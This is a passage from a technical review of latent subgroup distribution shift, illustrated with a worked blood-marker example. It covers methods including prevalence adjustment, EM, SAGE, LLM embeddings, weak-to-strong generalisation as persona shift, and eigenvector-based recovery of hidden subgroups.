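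The same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, although accuracy falls there too. No single missing variable explains the Californian model's failures, so a developer who finds the right variable for one target may have to search again for the next.

### Other reasons for a changed relation

Liu and colleagues suggest that $p(Y \mid X)$ changes so often in tabular data because variables are missing. Their decomposition can't test this, because it would give the same result if the change had any other cause. Public health insurance, for instance, depends partly on each state's eligibility rules, as food stamps do in Reddy and colleagues' example. Taxi rides in New York and Bogotá may differ because of traffic, which varies within both cities, or because of the street layout, which is particular to each. Only the traffic explanation fits latent subgroup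 shift with overlap. Cai and colleagues also list changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour as possible causes.

The relation between features and label can even change because of how the model represents the features. Cai and colleagues studied a model that classifies land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary network with a *domain-adversarial* one, which learns features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. For the ordinary network, a changed distribution of the learned features accounted for the whole drop of 7.4 points. The domain-adversarial network did no better on the target images. The changed distribution accounted for only 1.7 points of its drop, but a changed relation between the learned features and the label added 5.3.

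Both analyses used the same images and labels, so the hidden groups were equally common in each. The second network probably discarded details that distinguish old images from new ones but also help to classify them. Hence $p(Y \mid X)$ can be stable while $p(Y \mid \phi(X))$ is not, where $\phi(X)$ is a summary of the features. An apparent hidden group may be information that the developer recorded but the model discarded.

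The decomposition can also miss a changed relation. It measures the change in a model's average error, so if the relation becomes easier to predict for some people and harder for others, the changes can cancel out and leave the middle part at zero.

### Language-model embeddings

If missing variables cause the trouble, general knowledge about the world might partly replace them. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to take this knowledge from a language model. They wrote each person's census record as simple sentences, such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and the model turned this text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*. A small neural network then predicted the label from the embedding.

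The three tasks were the census tasks in the table above: income, moving home and public health insurance. Each of 51 states or territories was the source for the other 50, which gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total. For each pair, Zeng and colleagues drew 20,000 people from the source for training and 20,000 from the target for testing. They again found that changes in $p(Y \mid X)$ cause most of the loss in performance, but their data come from the same surveys as Liu and colleagues' data, so this does not independently confirm the earlier result.

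Zeng and colleagues scored each method by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both labels equal weight. They took the pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point and counted how often each method won. Against methods that used the original table, the network with embeddings won 85 per cent of these pairs for income, 78 per cent for moving home and 45 per cent for public insurance. After they adjusted the network with data from 32 labelled people from the target (*fine-tuning*), the shares rose to 86, 86 and 56 per cent.

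The gains vary more between tasks in the 500 pairs per task where the relation changed most. Compared with the same kind of network on the original table, embeddings raised the score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving home, but lowered it for public insurance. Fine-tuning on the 32 people then added 5.4 points for public insurance, which put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. Across all 2,550 public-insurance pairs, fine-tuning added only 1.2 points on average.

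Even the versions without fine-tuning used some target labels, because Zeng and colleagues chose every method's settings using another 32 labelled people from the target. The results therefore don't show what a developer could do with no target labels. When they used all 64 people to choose settings, instead of keeping half for fine-tuning, the result for income was nearly as good as with fine-tuning.

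The language model computes an embedding from the recorded features, so the embedding adds no information about the person, whereas restoring education did. If different records always get different embeddings, then $p(Y \mid \text{embedding})$ equals $p(Y \mid X)$ in each state and changes by just as much between states. In the blood marker example, replacing the recorded value with the sentence "The marker is raised" would leave the risk at 0.633 in the source and 0.356 in the target. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge makes the relation more stable. This knowledge may help a small network find patterns that carry over better, for example by treating similar occupations alike, but it doesn't reveal which hidden group a person belongs to.

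Labelled data from the target population provides the missing information. Among 32 target patients in the blood marker example, about 17 would have a raised marker. About 6 of those would have the disease, whereas the source model would predict about 11. The sample is too small to estimate the true risk precisely, but it is enough to suggest that the source model's estimate is too high.

Zeng and colleagues also added a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia, or background on the state from GPT-4. Without fine-tuning, either description improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of moving home. With fine-tuning, the Wikipedia text added 1.4 points on average for public insurance but again worsened predictions of moving home. This may be because everyone in a state gets the same description, so a network trained on a single state is trained on only one description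 and cannot learn how a different economy would change the label.

### Confounders in text

Liu and colleagues expect fewer changes in $p(Y \mid X)$ for text than for tabular data, because a document usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A reader can tell whether a film review is favourable without knowing where the reviewer lives. But a classifier may use words that a reader would ignore.

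Landeiro and Culotta (2016) study text classification when a confounder's association with the label changes between training and testing. Suppose, for example, that half of a set of film reviews are about horror films. The word "blood" appears in 60 per cent of horror reviews and 5 per cent of the others, whether or not the reviewer liked the film. In the training data, 80 per cent of horror reviews and 20 per cent of the others are negative, so a review that contains "blood" has a 75 per cent chance of being negative. If these two rates of negative reviews swap in the test data, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and a classifier that treats "blood" as a bad sign is usually wrong about reviews that contain it.

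Half the reviews are still negative, half are still about horror films, and "blood" still appears in 32.5 per cent of them. Only the association between genre and opinion has changed. If each combination of genre and opinion is treated as a subgroup, this is a latent subgroup shift in which negative horror reviews fall from 40 to 10 per cent of the total. If the training data record the genre, a developer can estimate the effect of each word within each genre, then average the estimates in proportion to how common each genre is. The word "blood" then gets no weight, because it is unrelated to opinion within each genre.

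A researcher can create such a reversal by choosing which labelled reviews go into each set. This keeps the language within each combination the same, so the experiment tests a method only where its assumption holds. In practice, the way people write about a genre can change along with their opinion of it, and the assumption may then fail.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In the last of these applications, the hidden variable is inside a language model. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. A team at OpenAI introduced the setup in 2023 for experiments in which the weak model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system.

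Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat the problem as a shift in latent concepts. The source population is the strong model's answers before the new training, and the target population is the answers it would give if the training succeeded perfectly. $X$ is a query and $Y$ is the strong model's answer. The hidden variable $K$, which plays the part of $U$, is the mechanism that produces the answer, such as a persona the model adopts. (This "latent concept" is unrelated to the recorded concept $C$ that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use.) Training is supposed to change how often the model uses each persona, while the answers within each persona stay the same.

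The developer has queries paired with the strong model's original answers, and the same kind of queries paired with the weak model's answers, but no ideal answers from the target. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the distribution of queries doesn't change, so the developer can't learn anything about the shift from the queries alone and has to rely on the weak model's answers.

Under these assumptions, they prove that two common methods have errors that more data can't remove. The first, *weak training*, fits the strong model to the weak model's answers, sometimes along with its own original answers. They show that, in a regression version of the problem, this method converges to the wrong function because the original answers have the wrong mix of personas and the weak model's answers contain mistakes.

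The other method, *label refinement*, shows the strong model some of the weak answers as examples and asks it to write new ones, which then serve as training labels. The strong model can infer from the examples which persona the developer wants and answer with its own ability. The new labels have the distribution

$$\sum_k p(Y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x), \qquad \hat{q}(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, k'),$$

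where $P(k \mid x, k')$ is the probability that the strong model infers persona $k$ when the right one is $k'$. If it recognises the right persona 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the new labels come from the wrong one, however many queries it answers. These probabilities form a confusion matrix like the one in black box shift estimation, but refinement never corrects for it. The error may be small in practice, since it shrinks quickly when the personas' weak answers are easy to tell apart.

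Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third procedure does converge to the right answer. It separates the source answers into personas, estimates from the weak answers how common each persona should be, matches the two sets of personas, and recombines the strong model's answers in the new proportions. The proof requires that the data determine the personas uniquely and that each persona in the weak answers resemble its counterpart in the source answers more than any other persona there. Convergence can be very slow. In the regression examples, the upper bound on the error shrinks roughly as one over the eighth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 256 times as much data. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

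Somerstep and colleagues tested a simple version of it by teaching GPT-4o mini, as the strong model, to adopt a desired persona. The source mixed answers in a desirable persona with answers in an undesirable one, and four smaller models supplied the weak labels. A clustering algorithm divided the strong model's answers into groups, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the group closest to the smaller models' answers. They report that training on the weak labels made the answers less accurate, refinement kept them accurate but transferred the persona incompletely, and the clustering procedure avoided both problems. The experiment's design gave the clustering procedure an advantage, because the source was built from two distinct personas.

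The analogy with latent subgroup shift is close but inexact. Somerstep and colleagues hold the distribution of queries fixed, but if the kind of query is related to the persona, a change in the personas' frequencies would normally change that distribution. The strict definition therefore fits only when queries are independent of the persona, as in the version of the blood marker example where the marker is equally common in both groups. Somerstep and colleagues also let the weak model's answers change within a persona, which latent subgroup shift does not allow.

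Overlap also limits the analogy. The third procedure takes each persona's answers from the source, so it can bring out only abilities that the strong model already shows some of the time. A skill that never appears in the model's original answers is like a subgroup with no source patients. The experiment also does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning only changes how often a model uses its existing mechanisms. Somerstep and colleagues cite other theories of weak-to-strong generalisation, with different assumptions under which weak training is enough.

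## What unlabelled data from the target population can show

Unlabelled records are the easiest to collect because a hospital usually has its patients' test results long before their confirmed diagnoses. In the blood marker example, however, these records show only that 54 per cent of target patients have a raised marker. As explained earlier, covariate shift, label shift and the true mixture all fit that figure and the source records, but they imply risks for these patients of 0.633, 0.877 and 0.356 respectively.

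### Three explanations of the same records

The table shows three ways of filling in the missing diagnoses for 1,000 target patients. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that predicts disease whenever the marker is raised. This model is 78 per cent accurate in the source.

| Explanation | Raised, disease | Raised, healthy | Normal, disease | Normal, healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
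| Covariate shift | 342 | 198 | 63 | 397 | 73.9% |
| Label shift | 474 | 66 | 183 | 277 | 75.1% |
| Latent subgroup shift (the truth) | 192 | 348 | 142 | 318 | 51.0% |

Every row has 540 patients with a raised marker and 460 with a normal one, so a larger unlabelled sample would only confirm those totals.

Assuming latent subgroup shift from the start doesn't help, even if the number of subgroups is fixed at two. A change in the subgroups' prevalences produces the first row if they are patients with a raised marker and patients with a normal one, and the second row if they are the sick and the healthy. To arrive at the third row, a developer has to know something about the actual subgroups, such as how often each has a raised marker.

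*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that the accuracy column illustrates. Labelled source data, unlabelled target data and the assumptions about the shift together determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if they also determine $q(Y \mid X)$. A hospital that cannot work out the best model for its patients therefore cannot work out how accurate its current model is. It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for both covariate shift and label shift.

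Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error rate, then uses the share of target cases below that threshold as its estimate of the target error rate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. So the method suits many of the shifts researchers have collected, but Garg and colleagues say it must fail on others.

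A broader assumption might seem to avoid the choice between covariate shift and label shift. Under *factorizable joint shift*, the weight that turns the source distribution into the target distribution is a product of two functions, one of the features and one of the label:

$$\frac{q(x, y)}{p(x, y)} = u(x)\,v(y).$$

Covariate shift is the case where $v$ is constant, and label shift is the case where $u$ is constant. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, explains that any factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. But Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, had already shown that unlabelled target data do not determine $u$ and $v$ without further constraints. In the blood marker example, every disease frequency between 0 and 1 is compatible with both factorizable joint shift and the 54 per cent.

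This wider family still does not include the true target distribution. Multiplying by $u(x)\,v(y)$ cannot change the *odds ratio*, which here is the odds of disease with a raised marker divided by the odds with a normal one. That ratio is 10.8 in the source but 1.2 in the target. Even if the hospital knew the true disease frequency of 0.334, assuming factorizable joint shift would give a risk of 0.536 for a raised marker.

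### Shifts that leave no trace

The increase from 36 per cent in the source population to 54 per cent is at least a sign that something has changed. Some shifts leave no sign in the unlabelled data, as in the earlier variant where the marker is equally common in both groups. If half the patients in each group have a raised marker, a model that predicts disease whenever the marker is raised drops from 77 to 53 per cent accuracy, but the unlabelled records look the same as before.

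Garg and colleagues' method would give 77 per cent for both populations, because the model is equally confident about source and target patients. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that any estimate based on the features alone should then show no change in performance, however large the actual change is.

In the blood marker variant, the shift is undetectable even though the only change is in the prevalence of a subgroup that is unrelated to the features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls an undetectable shift pathological, but its example is more extreme, a complete reversal of the labels.

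Labels reveal both kinds of shift. A random sample of 100 target patients in the original example would include about 54 with a raised marker. About 34 of them would have the disease under covariate shift, 47 under label shift and 19 under the true mixture. Chance would rarely move the last figure by more than seven, so 100 diagnoses are enough to reject the two wrong explanations. The sample has to be random because hospitals tend to confirm diagnoses in patients whose doctors already suspect the disease, and a sample of those patients would overstate the risk.

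However, a count of 19 would not establish latent subgroup shift, because a stricter rule for diagnosing the disease could produce the same count. Also, 100 patients are enough to estimate the risk for two marker results, but far too few to learn a new relation between X-ray images and diagnoses. For rich features, a small labelled sample is more useful for choosing between a few candidate models than for fitting a new one.

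### When the training data record the subgroup

If the source hospital records each patient's subgroup, the target hospital can correct the model, as mentioned earlier, by estimating how common each subgroup is among its own patients. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the formula for this correction from the average over subgroups in the target population:

$$q(Y \mid x) = \sum_u q(Y \mid x, u)\,q(u \mid x).$$

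Everything within a subgroup is the same in both populations, so $p(Y \mid x, u)$ can replace $q(Y \mid x, u)$. Bayes' rule rewrites the other factor as $q(u \mid x) = q(x \mid u)\,q(u)/q(x)$. Here too the distribution within the subgroup is the same, so $q(x \mid u) = p(x \mid u)$. A second use of Bayes' rule, this time in the source, gives $p(x \mid u) = p(u \mid x)\,p(x)/p(u)$. Putting these together,

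$$q(Y \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \sum_u p(Y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every label, so there is no need to estimate it separately. The developer can leave it out and rescale the results so that the probabilities of all labels add up to one:

$$q(Y \mid x) \propto \sum_u p(Y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

The source hospital can estimate $p(Y \mid x, u)$, $p(u \mid x)$ and $p(u)$ from its own records. Only the target prevalences $q(u)$ are missing, and the unlabelled target records supply them, just as they supply label frequencies under label shift. In the blood marker example, where 30 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1 have a raised marker, group 1's share $s$ of the target population satisfies

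$$0.54 = 0.3\,(1 - s) + 0.6\,s,$$

which gives $s = 0.8$. The weights $q(u)/p(u)$ are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for group 0 and $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for group 1.

Two thirds of the source patients with a raised marker belong to group 0 and one third to group 1. For these patients the sum over subgroups is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 = 0.533$$

for disease, and by the same calculation 0.967 for no disease. The two add up to 1.5, and $0.533/1.5$ is 0.356, the correct risk. (The total of 1.5 is $q(x)/p(x)$, the weight that the covariate-shift correction would have used.) For a normal marker, the formula gives the correct 0.309.

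The hospital can check these two predicted risks, which it derived from one number, $s$, without any target diagnoses. If the rates of disease among 100 labelled target patients were far from 0.356 and 0.309, something within the groups must have changed, or the estimate of $s$ must be wrong.

In the simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, one subgroup made up 10 per cent of the source and 90 per cent of the target. The uncorrected model had an AUROC of 0.686 in the target. The adjustment formula, with the subgroup known, reached 0.917, close to the 0.919 of a model trained on labelled target data. The correction could improve the AUROC because the right order of patients differed between the two populations, unlike in the blood marker example. In the source, the adjusted model scored only 0.784, compared with 0.956 for the uncorrected one, so each hospital needs its own version. Adapting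 the model to another hospital requires only a new estimate of $q(u)$, not retraining.

### When labels and groups shift separately

The adjustment formula assumes that each group keeps its own frequency of disease. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, drop that assumption. They treat each combination of label and recorded group as a subgroup, as in the earlier example of horror films and bad reviews, and assume only that the features keep the same distribution within each combination. The blood marker is too simple for this, because there are four combinations and the hospital observes only one percentage, but an X-ray contains far more information.

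To estimate how common each combination is, Sun and colleagues use *expectation maximisation* (EM), a method that improves a guess in repeated rounds. In the example with the blood marker and the original two groups, the hospital would first guess that group 1 makes up 20 per cent of the target, as in the source. Under that guess, a target patient belongs to group 1 with probability 1/3 if the marker is raised and 1/8 if it is normal. The average of these probabilities over all target patients is 23.8 per cent, which becomes the new guess. The next round gives 27.7 per cent, and the guesses settle at 80 per cent.

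EM uses the classifier's probabilities directly, so they have to be *calibrated*, meaning that among cases with a predicted probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are positive. Neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and Sun and colleagues found it important to correct them before running EM.

They tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the label and sex as the group. They built 21 target populations in which the association between sex and effusion ranged from strong in one direction to strong in the other, and trained the models near one end of that range. The uncorrected model got steadily worse as the association moved away from its training value. Models that ignored sex did about equally well across all the targets. The adapted model, using only 64 or 512 unlabelled X-rays from each target, did better than both over most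 of the range. It had no advantage over models that ignored sex when sex and effusion were unrelated, because sex then didn't help predict effusion.

This test was favourable because Sun and colleagues created the shifts by resampling, which kept the X-rays within each combination the same, and because sex is easier to see on these X-rays than the disease is (an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion). On four standard image and text benchmarks, the results were mixed. Average accuracy rose from 93.2 to 95.2 per cent on pictures of birds, where unusual combinations of bird and background were more common in the target. It hardly changed on two benchmarks with little shift. It fell from 88.0 to 85.0 per cent on online comments, where the most common combination was even more common in the target. Sun and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected model benefited from having specialised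 in that combination.

*Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to several training hospitals and to group variables with many values. The main version of the method needs the group variable in the target data, but not the labels. If the group variable is missing, the method replaces it with a placeholder and estimates only how common each label is. It then assumes that $p(Y \mid X)/p(Y)$ is the same at every hospital up to a rescaling, which is in effect the label shift assumption. In the blood marker example, with one training hospital and no record of the target patients' groups, this version would again give a risk of 0.877.

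All these methods depend on estimating proportions, even when the source completely lacks one combination of label and background. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* covers this case. The developer needs one proportion in the target for the background with the missing combination, and only the ratio of two proportions for the other background.

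### How precise the estimated prevalence is

The estimate of $s$ depends on a difference between groups. If $\hat a$ is the observed share of target patients with a raised marker, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares in the two groups, then

$$\hat s = \frac{\hat a - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call this a *ratio estimator* and study it for label frequencies, but the mathematics is the same for subgroups. If the source rates are known exactly, the standard error of $\hat s$ with $n$ target patients is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ divided by the difference $a_1 - a_0$. With 1,000 target patients, the share of raised markers has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.30 gives a standard error of about 0.05 for $\hat s$. The hospital can then be fairly confident that $s$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, which puts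 the risk for a raised marker between 0.33 and 0.39.

Now suppose that the marker is raised in 35 per cent of group 1 instead of 60. The difference between the groups falls from 30 points to 5, and the standard error rises to about 0.30. Any value of $s$ from 0.2 to 1 is plausible, and the risk for a raised marker could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.69. The top of that range is the uncorrected figure, so the hospital could not tell whether it needed a correction. It would need about 36,000 target patients to bring the standard error down to 0.05. If there were no difference between the groups, the hospital could not detect the shift with any number of patients.

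The source rates are also estimates, and their error can matter more. Among 1,000 source patients, only 200 belong to group 1. Vaz and colleagues' formula then gives a standard error of about 0.11 for $s$ in the original example, twice the earlier figure, and an unlimited supply of target patients would only lower it to 0.09. They prove that no method's worst-case squared error can shrink faster than in proportion to one over the size of the smaller of the two samples.

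Finding out which group a few target patients belong to can therefore be worthwhile. A random sample of 100 patients whose group the hospital has recorded gives a standard error of 0.04, slightly smaller than the standard error from 1,000 patients with only a marker result. Vaz and colleagues describe a way to combine both kinds of record.

A small difference between groups also magnifies any error in the assumptions. Suppose, in both groups, the target hospital's laboratory reports a raised marker 3 percentage points more often than the source hospital's. In the original example, this moves the estimate of $s$ from 0.8 to 0.9. If the difference between the groups were 5 points, the estimate would move from 0.8 to 1.4, which is impossible. Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink with more data.

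Vaz and colleagues set estimates above 1 to 1 and negative ones to 0, which reduces the average error. The original estimate is still worth checking, because if it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 by more than chance can explain, the groups have not kept the same features. An estimate inside the range is only weak evidence that they have, because with one marker and two groups, any observed share between 30 and 60 per cent corresponds to some value of $s$ in that range.

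### Adapting a model from published summaries

A hospital that can't release individual records may still publish statistics about its patients. If it reports that 80 per cent of them belong to group 1, $s$ doesn't need to be estimated, and the weights 0.25 and 4 can be calculated directly. SAGE, the September 2026 method from *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, also uses the subgroups' average features and outcomes. Average outcomes contain information about labels, so SAGE has an advantage over methods that rely on unlabelled records.

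SAGE starts from a model fitted to the source and makes one correction to its parameters. Fitting a model brings the average *gradient* of the loss to zero, which means that no small change in the parameters would reduce the source error. In the target population the average gradient is usually not zero, and it would show which way to move the parameters. Computing it directly requires individual target records. Instead, SAGE uses the source records to fit a regression that predicts each person's gradient from their subgroup, features and outcome. It then multiplies the regression coefficients by the differences between the target and source summaries. The corrected parameters are

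$$\hat\theta_{\text{SAGE}} = \hat\theta_{\text{source}} - \gamma\,\hat H^{-1}\,\hat\Psi,$$

where $\hat\Psi$ is the estimated target gradient, $\hat H$ measures the curvature of the source loss, and $\gamma$ is the size of the step. The best step size is

$$\gamma = \frac{1/n_s + \delta^2}{1/n_s + \delta^2 + 1/n_t}.$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of people represented in the source data and the target summaries, and $\delta^2$ is the strength of the shift. SAGE estimates $\delta^2$ from how much the source and target summaries differ beyond what chance would explain. With 1,000 source records and $\delta^2 = 0.01$, the step is about 0.90 if the target summaries describe 800 people and 0.10 if they describe 10.

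The formula for the step size depends on a *random shift* assumption, which is that the target population can be divided into many small regions of equal probability and the source gives each region an independent random weight. Both $p(X)$ and $p(Y \mid X)$ can change, but in no systematic direction. In a shift between a few subgroups, the weights within a subgroup are not independent. In the blood marker example, everyone in group 0 is four times as common in the source as in the target, and everyone in group 1 is a quarter as common. The proof that SAGE reduces the average error in large samples therefore doesn't apply to this kind of shift, although summaries for the right subgroups may still improve the predictions.

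In one experiment, a model learned to predict blood lead levels from 1,000 people in one year of an American health survey, and was then applied to survey years at least ten years away. The reported subgroups were racial groups. Over 15 pairs of years, the average squared error was 0.107 without correction. SAGE reduced it to 0.074 with summaries of 800 people and to 0.085 with summaries of ten people. A full step ($\gamma = 1$) did equally well with 800 people, but with ten people it sometimes did worse than no correction. Some of the longest gaps did not fit the random shift assumption, so the method can help even when the assumption is only partly true.

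SAGE also improved sales forecasts for all nine target stores in another dataset. In a third test, the source data came from California hospitals and the task was to predict how much Medicare, the American public insurance programme, paid for each type of treatment. SAGE reduced the error by 26 to 39 per cent in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but hardly changed it in Indiana and Missouri. SAGE takes a single step based on how the loss behaves near the source model, and this approximation becomes less accurate the further the best target model is from the source model.

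## Recovering the hidden subgroups from proxies and concepts

The adjustment formula requires information about each subgroup in the source population. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the proxy $W$ and the concept $C$ can be enough to recover this information when nobody has recorded the subgroups. Their proof adapts a 2014 result on causal effects by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl, and each step is a calculation that a hospital could carry out on its own data.

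### What has to be true

The method assumes a causal graph in which the subgroup $U$ influences all four recorded variables. The features influence the label only through the concept $C$, and the proxy $W$ is connected only to $U$. In the earlier medical example, $U$ is income, $C$ is a physician's summary and $W$ is the patient's region.

The method relies on two consequences of this graph. Among patients with the same income and summary, the rest of the record gives no further information about the diagnosis. Among patients with the same income, region is unrelated to the record, the summary and the diagnosis.

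The features and the proxy each need at least as many values as there are subgroups. The calculation doesn't determine how many subgroups there are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest assuming by default that there are as many subgroups as proxy values, and merging some of those values if the developer believes there are fewer subgroups.

The subgroups must also differ in $p(Y \mid C, u)$, the probability of the label for a given concept. The method could not distinguish two income groups with the same risk at every summary. The features and the proxy must also depend on the subgroup strongly enough for the matrices below to have inverses. Overlap must hold, and the distribution of the other variables within each subgroup must be the same at both hospitals.

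### Separating two groups of patients

The blood marker example needs a proxy and a concept before the method can work on it. For the proxy, suppose the source hospital records whether each patient lives in a certain district, and that 20 per cent of group 0 and 90 per cent of group 1 do. For the concept, suppose physicians summarise each case as "raised", "normal" or "unclear". The summary usually restates the marker result. But 48 of the 800 source patients in group 0 and 32 of the 200 in group 1 get "unclear", whatever their marker shows, and their risk of disease is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. (The risks for the other two summaries can be chosen so that every earlier figure in the example stays the same.)

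Consider only the patients whose summary is "unclear". Let $x$ stand for a raised marker, $w$ for living in the district and $y$ for having the disease. The hospital can count all the following proportions without knowing anyone's group:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & p(w) \\ p(x) & p(x,w) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.48 \\ 0.42 & 0.252 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} p(y) & p(y,w) \\ p(y,x) & p(y,x,w) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.204 \\ 0.216 & 0.0936 \end{pmatrix}.$$

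The entries of $B$ count the same patients as those of $A$, but only if they have the disease. Both matrices are sums over the two groups. Group 0 makes up 60 per cent of these patients, and 30 per cent of its members have a raised marker. Group 1 makes up 40 per cent, with a raised marker in 60 per cent of its members. So

$$A = 0.6 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} + 0.4 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

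Within a group, patients with the same summary have the same risk whatever their marker result and wherever they live. Each group's contribution to $B$ is therefore its contribution to $A$ multiplied by its risk. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two groups' contributions to $A$, then $B = 0.8\,A_0 + 0.3\,A_1$.

The hospital doesn't know $A_0$ or $A_1$, but it can still find the two multipliers. For any number $\lambda$,

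$$B - \lambda A = (0.8 - \lambda)\,A_0 + (0.3 - \lambda)\,A_1.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, group 0 drops out and only a multiple of $A_1$ is left. The rows of a single group's matrix are proportional to each other, so its determinant is zero. The hospital therefore looks for the values of $\lambda$ that make the determinant of $B - \lambda A$ zero. With the observed proportions, this condition simplifies to

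$$\lambda^2 - 1.1\,\lambda + 0.24 = 0,$$

and the solutions are 0.8 and 0.3, the disease risks of the two groups.

These solutions are the *eigenvalues* of the matrix $A^{-1}B$. Each eigenvalue has a *left eigenvector*, a row of numbers that the matrix only scales by that eigenvalue. Here the left eigenvectors are $(1, 0.2)$ for 0.8 and $(1, 0.9)$ for 0.3. The second entry of each is the share of one group that lives in the district, $p(w \mid u)$. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, but the first entry has to be 1, which fixes the scale.

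For any number of subgroups, the general form is

$$A^{-1}B = S^{-1} \Lambda S,$$

where $\Lambda$ has the subgroups' label probabilities $p(y \mid c, u)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each row of $S$ holds a 1 followed by one subgroup's probabilities for the proxy values.

The calculation gives two pairs of numbers, a risk of 0.8 with a district share of 0.2 and a risk of 0.3 with a district share of 0.9. It doesn't determine which pair belongs to "group 0", or whether the higher-risk group is the poorer one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues sort the subgroups by label probability. The names don't affect prediction, because the adjustment formula sums over all subgroups and their order doesn't change the total. But a hospital would need them to find out which patients its model predicts poorly for.

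This takes enough data to distinguish the determinant of $A$ from zero, because computing $A^{-1}$ means dividing by it. The determinant is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (0.6 - 0.3) \times (0.9 - 0.2)$, or 0.0504. With 80 "unclear" patients, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.027, so chance could bring the estimate close to zero. With 800, the standard error is about 0.009. If the two groups had the same marker rates or lived in the district equally often, the determinant would be zero.

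It would also be zero for patients whose summary is "raised", because they all have a raised marker, which makes the two rows of $A$ the same. The concept has to capture everything in the features that is relevant to the label within a subgroup, but the features must still vary for at least one value of the concept.

### From the proxy to a prediction

Once the hospital knows $p(w \mid u)$, it can find the other quantities by solving linear equations. The first is the mix of groups among patients with each marker result. Of source patients with a raised marker, 43.3 per cent live in the district. Since 90 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of the other group live there, group 1's share of these patients is $(0.433 - 0.2)/0.7$, or one third. Of source patients with a normal marker, 28.75 per cent live in the district, so group 1's share is one eighth.

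The hospital can use these shares to work out how often each group has a raised marker. It can then estimate the target prevalences from the unlabelled records, as if it had recorded the group. The weights are again 0.25 for group 0 and 4 for group 1.

The hospital also needs the risk within each group for each marker result. Among source patients with a raised marker, 45.4 per cent of those in the district have the disease, compared with 77.1 per cent of the others. Group 1 makes up about 69 per cent of these district patients and 6 per cent of the others. These figures give two equations for the two unknown risks, which are 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. The adjustment formula then gives the correct risk of 0.356 for a target patient with a raised marker, even though neither hospital recorded anyone's group.

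Only the first step uses the concept, to help determine $p(w \mid u)$. A hospital that could find out the income of a few hundred source patients might estimate $p(w \mid u)$ directly and do without the concept. In that case it wouldn't matter if the features also affected the label directly.

### If a variable is missing or an arrow is added

The method can't work without the proxy because there would be too many unknowns. For the "unclear" patients, the hospital can calculate seven independent proportions from three yes-or-no variables. Two groups have seven unknowns: one group's share of the patients, and each group's marker, district and disease rates. Without the district, the hospital has three proportions for five unknowns, and many different pairs of groups fit those proportions.

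Because there are seven proportions and seven unknowns, the results also give little indication of errors. An eigenvalue below 0 or above 1 would show that an assumption was wrong or the sample too small. But many tables that don't come from two groups still produce eigenvalues between 0 and 1. A better check is to repeat the calculation for another value of the concept, if there is one for which the features vary, because $p(w \mid u)$ should be the same for both values.

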